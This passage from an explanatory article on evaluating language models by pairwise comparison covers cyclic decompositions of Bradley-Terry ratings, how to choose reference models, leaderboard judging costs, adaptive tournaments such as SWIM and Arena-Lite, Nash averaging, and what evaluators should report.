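Here s(A) is the average of A's log-odds against all the models, counting 0 for A against itself. The remainder, c(A, B), is the cyclic part. Adding the log-odds around a loop, m(A, B) + m(B, C) + m(C, A), cancels the scores and leaves only the cyclic part.

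In the cycle of 60% win rates, every score is 0 and the results are entirely cyclic, with a loop total of 211 Elo points. In the triple from Xu and colleagues, the loop total is 33 points, or 11 for each pair. Here the cyclic part accounts for less than 1% of the sum of the squared log-odds, so a single scale describes these three models very well. The triple has a cyclic part even though it contains no actual cycle, because any departure from Bradley-Terry counts towards that part.

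The decomposition puts GPT-4 Turbo 11 points above GPT-4o, compared with 10 in the Bradley-Terry fit. The leads differ slightly because the decomposition averages log-odds, whereas the Bradley-Terry fit matches win totals. Okahara and colleagues point out that, with win-loss data, a Bradley-Terry fit may not recover the decomposition's scores even if the design is balanced.

Noise also creates a cyclic part. Twenty models have 171 independent cyclic terms, and with a limited number of verdicts almost none of them will be exactly zero. Okahara and colleagues therefore include the cyclic terms in an intransitive version of the Bradley-Terry model:

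chance that A beats B = σ(s(A) − s(B) + c(A, B) + effects of known features of the pair)

Okahara and colleagues' method shrinks the cyclic terms towards zero unless the data clearly support them. It estimates the probability that the win rates satisfy weak, moderate or strong stochastic transitivity. Strong transitivity would be especially useful to an evaluator because it rules out reversals between references. The method can also group models whose order is uncertain instead of forcing a complete ranking. Okahara and colleagues applied it to dominance contests between animals, so their work doesn't test its value for language models.

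Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, try to remove cycles before fitting the ratings. They use GPT-5.2 to paraphrase each prompt several times, and a judge compares every pair of models on each paraphrase. They then count the cycles among three or four models, discard the paraphrases with too many, and fit either Bradley-Terry or the Davidson model, which adds a parameter for ties.

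Filtering can remove unreliable judgments but can't fix reversals that come from averaging over prompts. In the earlier coding and writing example, no single prompt produces a cycle, so the filter would keep every prompt and the ranking would still depend on the reference. Filtering may also change what the benchmark measures. Cycles are most common when answers are close in quality, so the filter may discard many of the prompts on which the models are most alike.

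### Why Bradley-Terry is still a useful summary

When every pair of models is compared equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks the models by their average win rate, even if its assumptions are false. The fitted scores must reproduce each model's total number of wins. Model A's predicted total is the sum of σ(s(A) − s(B)) over its opponents B. If we add ½ for A against itself, the sum runs over all the models, so it is the same increasing function of the score for every model. A model with more wins must therefore have a higher score.

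In a balanced round robin, the ranking averages over all the models as references, so no single one determines the order. Gao and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry and plain win rates gave mostly the same rankings when the judge had to choose a winner.

Bradley-Terry is more useful when the data are somewhat uneven. Weak opponents raise a model's plain average win rate, while Bradley-Terry adjusts for their strength. It can also estimate the result for two models that were never compared, and extra terms can correct for known biases.

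The approximation is usually good for whole models, whose average win rates contained no cycles in Xu and colleagues' balanced data, and it is most reliable for models that are far apart. In Xu and colleagues' triple, GPT-4o is 131 to 164 points above Claude 3 Opus whichever of the three models is the reference. GPT-4 Turbo's 10-point lead over GPT-4o is much less secure, because it is 33 points with Claude 3 Opus as the reference and disappears with either of the other two.

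## How should an evaluator choose a reference model, or do without one?

An evaluator with two or three models should compare them directly, without an outside reference. For a leaderboard of many models, a middling reference is usually good enough to separate models that differ widely. Models that finish close together also need direct comparisons.

### Two or three models

A paper on a new alignment method mainly has to show that the method beats the best existing one. In this case, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using the new model as the reference and drawing no conclusions about how the older models compare with each other. The starting model is a poor substitute for the best existing method because most trained models beat it easily.

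Direct comparison also requires fewer judgments. Suppose A would beat B 55% of the time, which takes 617 informative prompts to detect. If the evaluator compares A and B directly and there are no ties, every prompt is informative, so 617 judgments are enough. If the evaluator instead compares each model with a reference of the same strength, only about half the prompts are informative. The evaluator then needs about 1,230 prompts with two judgments on each, roughly four times as many judgments.

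Some evaluators have several separate questions to answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a paper with a new method, an enhanced version and a cheaper version that uses a smaller model. They would compare the new method with a standard baseline, the enhanced version with the new method, and the cheaper version with either or both. The paper would then report those win rates without needing to rank all the models.

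With three models and N prompts, comparing all pairs takes 3N judgments, the same as comparing each model with an outside reference. If the models are about equally good and Bradley-Terry holds, a direct comparison of A and B gives about twice as much information as comparing both with a third model. Comparing all pairs provides both direct and indirect evidence, while an outside reference provides only indirect evidence, so comparing all pairs gives about three times as much information in total. It can also reveal a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

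Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs only for up to three models. With four models, comparing all pairs takes 6N judgments instead of 4N but, by the same reasoning, gives about four times as much information, so it will often be worth the extra judgments.

### What a leaderboard costs

The amount of judging required differs much more for a leaderboard. This table assumes 20 models and 800 prompts, with one judgment per pair of answers. Judging both answer orders would double every figure except those in the first row.

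| Design | Judgments for 20 models | Judgments to add one more |
|---|---|---|
| Score each answer separately | 16,000 | 800 |
| One outside reference | 16,000 | 800 |
| Three references, with one assigned to each prompt | 16,000 | 800 |
| Three references on every prompt | 48,000 | 2,400 |
| 20 random pairs of models on each prompt | 16,000 | 1,600 |
| A knockout tournament on each prompt | 15,200 | Up to 16,000 |
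| About log₂(M) chosen opponents for each new model | 52,000 | 4,000 |
| Full round robin | 152,000 | 16,000 |

### Choosing a single reference

Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise using existing leaderboards to rule out the strongest and weakest models, then running a small pilot to check that the chosen reference is informative. To test the pilot, they picked ten prompts and a few models at random, calculated the informative share for each of their 22 possible references, and repeated this 30 times. The correlation between the pilot's shares and those on the full benchmark was above 0.86 with at least three models and above 0.91 with at least eight.

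A pilot to choose the reference model adds few judgments to an evaluation. With ten prompts, testing all 20 models on a leaderboard as possible references takes 1,900 judgments, about 12% as many as the main evaluation. Testing five candidates against eight other models takes 400.

The pilot is better at rejecting bad references than at finding the best one. It consistently put the strongest and weakest models among the three least informative. But 20 of the 22 references had true shares between 53% and 61%, too close for ten prompts to separate reliably. The highest share in the pilot was 65%, above any reference's true share, which is expected when picking the highest of many noisy estimates. Even a reference with an average share can produce a poor ranking, as Qwen3 235B did.

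*The Progress Illusion* found no clear rule for choosing a reference by its strength. It divided its 20 AlpacaEval references into four groups by human ranking. From the strongest group to the weakest, the average tau with the human ranking was 0.75, 0.75, 0.74 and 0.71. Differences between this experiment and the one behind the advice to choose a middling model explain most of their apparent disagreement.

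The main difference is that none of the references in Xu, Gaur and colleagues' experiment dominated the other models as o3 did in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment. Xu, Gaur and colleagues' strongest references won only 22% to 45% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, so their experiment hardly tested what happens when a reference is far too strong. It did include one reference that was far too weak, ChatGLM2 6B. Without that model, the weakest group's average would be 0.72.

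They also measured agreement only with human voters. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' inverted U is clearest when results are compared with the same judge's round robin, because disagreements between the judge and people then don't obscure the effect of the reference. When results were compared with the human ranking, the weak Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.45 with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, only slightly below the average of 0.48.

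For pairs of models with win rates within five points of each other, the weakest group of references had a tau of 0.30, compared with 0.17 to 0.22 for the other groups, but those pairs were probably easier to rank. A weak reference compresses win rates, so a five-point gap against it reflects a bigger difference in quality than the same gap against a stronger reference.

Together, the two papers support avoiding any reference that beats, or loses to, nearly all the tested models. Among the remaining candidates, strength seems to matter much less. Don-Yehiya and colleagues stress that "mediocre" is relative to the models being compared, so an evaluator who cares mostly about the top of a leaderboard needs a stronger reference and has to replace it as models improve.

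### Using several references

At three times the cost of a single reference, WildBench's averaged score agrees better with human voters than the single references do, mainly for models with similar scores:

| Pairs of models | Average of three | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 2 70B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 points | 0.46 | −0.33 | 0.00 | −0.43 |
| Within 5 points | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
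| Within 10 points | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| All pairs | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The top row includes very few pairs. Within 10 points, Claude 3 Haiku alone does as well as the average, and over all 210 pairs the average matches the human order on only about one more pair than Haiku does. Some of the improvement may also come from having three times as many verdicts, which would reduce noise even if all three references were equally strong.

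Xu, Gaur and colleagues tested mixed references on AlpacaEval. They picked one reference at random for each prompt, which avoided increasing the number of judgments, and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results. Tau with the human ranking was between 0.67 and 0.72, depending on which strength groups they mixed. This was slightly below the averages for single references. For models within two points of each other, tau was never above 0.08.

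Mixing references can add noise if two tested models are compared with different references on the same prompt, since one reference may be easier to beat. An evaluator who wants to mix references without running more comparisons should therefore assign one reference to each prompt and use it for every tested model.

Avoiding a bad reference matters more than adding good ones. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues chose references at random, the ranking from a single reference had an average tau of about 0.92 with the round-robin ranking. Using all 22 references would raise that to 1 by definition, a gain of 0.08. Replacing o3, which has a tau of 0.82, with a typical reference gains 0.10 without requiring more comparisons.

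### Comparing all pairs, or a sample of them

A full round robin removes the need for a reference, but for 20 models it takes 9.5 times as many judgments as comparing each model with one reference. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, it ordered only four or five more of the 190 pairs the way the human ranking did. With length control, the round robin raised the Spearman correlation with the human ranking from 95.0% to 96.4%.

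Without length control, two of the five extra pairs depended on Xu and colleagues' use of the judge's probabilities to fit the scores, which made a 90% preference count for more than a 55% one. When they recorded only which model won, tau fell from 0.684 to 0.663. Where a judge's probabilities are available, using them takes much less computation than making more comparisons.

An evaluator can also compare random pairs of models and keep the total at 16,000 judgments. Gao and colleagues tested ways to divide a fixed number of such judgments and found that agreement with the human ranking fell when they made more comparisons on each prompt and used fewer prompts. Comparing 20 random pairs on each of 800 prompts is therefore better than comparing all 190 pairs on 84 prompts.

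Each pair of models would then be compared on only about 84 prompts, too few to distinguish two close models directly. But the Bradley-Terry fit combines these results with indirect evidence from all the other pairs. If the models are close and the verdicts are independent, this gives about twice as much information about the difference between two models as an outside reference does, because every judgment involves two tested models instead of one. The real gain is probably smaller, since comparing all the models with the same reference answers removes some of the noise from comparisons between them.

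### Tournaments that choose the opponents

Adaptive tournaments save judgments by matching models of similar strength, whose contests are the hardest to predict. Xu and colleagues' version is called Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM). It builds the ranking one model at a time:

1. The ranking starts with one randomly chosen model.
2. A new model faces a random model from the ranking on every prompt.
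3. A Bradley-Terry fit uses the result to estimate the new model's score.
4. The new model faces the ranked model with the closest score that it hasn't met yet, and the fit updates all the scores.
5. Step 4 repeats until the new model has met about log₂(M) opponents, where M is the number of models already ranked. It then joins the ranking.

For example, if the new model beats its first opponent 76% of the time, the fit places it about 200 Elo points higher. Its next opponent is the ranked model closest to that level. SWIM can bring the new model close to its correct place after a single match because it uses the win rate, while binary search would use only the fact that the new model won.

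Ranking 20 models with SWIM takes 65 of the 190 possible pairings, or about 34%, and adding a 21st model takes five more. The share falls as the leaderboard grows, and with 100 models it is about 11% (567 of 4,950 pairings).

Xu and colleagues tested SWIM on random subsets of their 20 models, with 2,000 trials at each subset size. Its rankings agreed with the human ranking almost exactly as well as the full round robin did, and better than AlpacaEval's own ranking. They didn't test it with length control, which had improved AlpacaEval's ranking far more than the round robin had. SWIM also compares only some pairs of models, so its scores can depend on which pairs it compares when the Bradley-Terry model doesn't hold.

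Other projects use similar methods. *Decentralized Arena* (2025) places each new model by binary search, then refines its position through comparisons with its neighbours. The models also judge each other. *Fewer Battles, More Gain* chooses the pairs expected to most reduce uncertainty in the scores.

For a small group of models, these methods save few comparisons. *DR-Arena* (2026) ranked six AI research agents with a Swiss-style tournament, in which agents repeatedly face opponents with similar ratings. The usual minimum is three rounds, but the tournament had four to reduce noise from the early rounds. Four rounds of three matches make 12 pairings, while a full round robin needs only 15.

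Arena-Lite, which Son, Oh and colleagues introduced in 2025, runs a knockout tournament for each prompt. Each match eliminates one model, so 20 models need 19 matches per prompt, one fewer than comparing each model with an outside reference. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the matches from all the prompts then ranks the models. Son and colleagues report more reliable rankings than with a fixed reference, even with small sets of prompts or weaker judges.

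Knockouts produce the most data about the best models, which keep winning and meeting each other, while a model that usually loses in the first round plays little more than once per prompt. Knockouts therefore suit an evaluator looking for the best model, but not one who needs to rank weak models accurately. They can also bias results, because a model reaches the later rounds only on prompts where it has already won, so a specialist's later matches are mostly in its best subjects.

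The tournament format can matter too. *ArenaRL* (2026) used tournaments between eight answers as the training signal for AI agents. Agents trained with a seeded knockout, in which an initial ranking decides who meets whom, had an average win rate of 32.5%, against 32.9% for a full round robin. Swiss and double-elimination tournaments did worse. This is only indirect evidence for leaderboards, because the aim was to train a better model rather than rank existing ones.

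### Scoring each answer separately

A judge can also give each answer a score without seeing any other. This needs no reference, costs no more than using one and avoids position bias. Gao and colleagues had judges score answers from 0 to 9, then ranked the 18 models by average score. The table gives tau with the human ranking:

| Prompts and judge | Separate scores | One reference | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
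| Arena-Hard, GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| AlpacaEval, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Scoring each answer separately did best on Arena-Hard with the two GPT-4 judges, but worst in the other four rows. Gao and colleagues found that smaller open judges gave most answers nearly the same score, so the averages barely distinguished the models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues add that scores tend to be less stable than comparisons when the judge or its instructions change. An evaluator should therefore rely on a judge's scores only after testing them against human rankings.

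### Rankings that accept cycles

Some methods don't assume that models can be ranked on a single scale. A maximal lottery, for example, assigns each model a probability, chosen so that no model wins more often than it loses against an opponent drawn with those probabilities.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from Go. A version of AlphaGo with a value network (V) beat a version with a policy network (P) 70% of the time. P always beat another program, Zen, but Zen beat V 60% of the time. The maximal lottery for these results picks V 62.5% of the time, Zen 25% and P 12.5%. Against that mixture, each program wins half its games.

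Nash averaging, introduced by Balduzzi and colleagues, turns this idea into a rating. Two imaginary players each choose a model at random, with probabilities they set themselves, and the payoff is the log-odds that one player's model beats the other's. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing their own probabilities. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads probability most evenly across the models. A model's rating is its average payoff against an opponent who plays the equilibrium probabilities. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that Balduzzi and colleagues had rediscovered maximal lotteries and extended them to other kinds of payoff.

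The main advantage of Nash averaging is that copies of a model don't affect the others' ratings. In the earlier cycle of 60% win rates, adding a copy of B lifted A 35 Elo points above C. Under Nash averaging, the two copies would share B's probability, and all the models would stay tied. Adding a weak model that loses to every other model wouldn't change their ratings either, since its probability would be zero.

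On ordinary leaderboards, though, Nash averaging has a serious drawback: it can bring back a single reference model. If one model beats every other head to head, the equilibrium puts all its weight on that model, so every rating comes from comparisons with it. The strongest model is usually a bad reference. Xu and colleagues found no cycles between whole models, so this would happen on their leaderboard unless the top models tied exactly. If the best two were nearly equal, a few changed verdicts could switch the reference from one to the other.

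When there is a cycle at the top, the models in the equilibrium mixture all get the same rating, as V, P and Zen would. That may be accurate, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose one. Balduzzi and colleagues also extended Elo with extra terms for cycles, which is more useful for prediction. Ordinary Elo gave V a 41% chance of beating P, while the extended version gave 72%, close to the actual 70%.

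Nash averaging can also weight tasks or prompts by treating them as the models' opponents. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) warns that the ratings may then depend on only a few tasks, however many the evaluator has collected. Because copies of a task have no effect, the evaluator also cannot give important tasks more weight. A benchmark that includes many coding prompts because users often ask about code would lose that emphasis.

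### What to report

Evaluators who publish a win rate should report the exact version of the reference model, the settings used to generate its answers, the judge, and how they handled answer order and ties. Naming the benchmark isn't enough, because different papers use different reference models for the same benchmark.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend also reporting the reference's informative share. For two models, the counts behind that share are even more useful. Suppose A gets the better verdict on 90 of 800 prompts, B gets it on 70, and both get the same verdict on the other 640. The informative share is 20%. If no verdicts are ties, A's win rate is 2.5 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval for that lead of about −0.6 to 5.6 points. Readers can see from the counts that only 160 prompts distinguish the models and that B could be the better one.

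The interval should be for the difference between the models' win rates, because separate intervals for each win rate ignore that both models answered the same prompts. On a leaderboard, models whose order is uncertain can share a rank.

Any claim that one model is better than another should include their head-to-head win rate. This is practical even on a large leaderboard if the evaluator compares only the closest or most important models head-to-head. For example, if comparing 20 models with a single reference takes 16,000 judgments, a round robin among the top five takes another 8,000. The total of 24,000 is less than a sixth of the judgments needed for a full round robin among all 20.

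A second reference is a useful check on the rest of the ranking. It should differ from the original in strength and, if possible, in what it does well, since two references of equal overall strength can still favour different kinds of model. Retesting five models against the second reference on all 800 prompts takes 4,000 judgments. The evaluator should choose the second reference before seeing any results, and publish both rankings even if they disagree. If two models change order by more than noise would explain, separate results for each type of prompt may show why.
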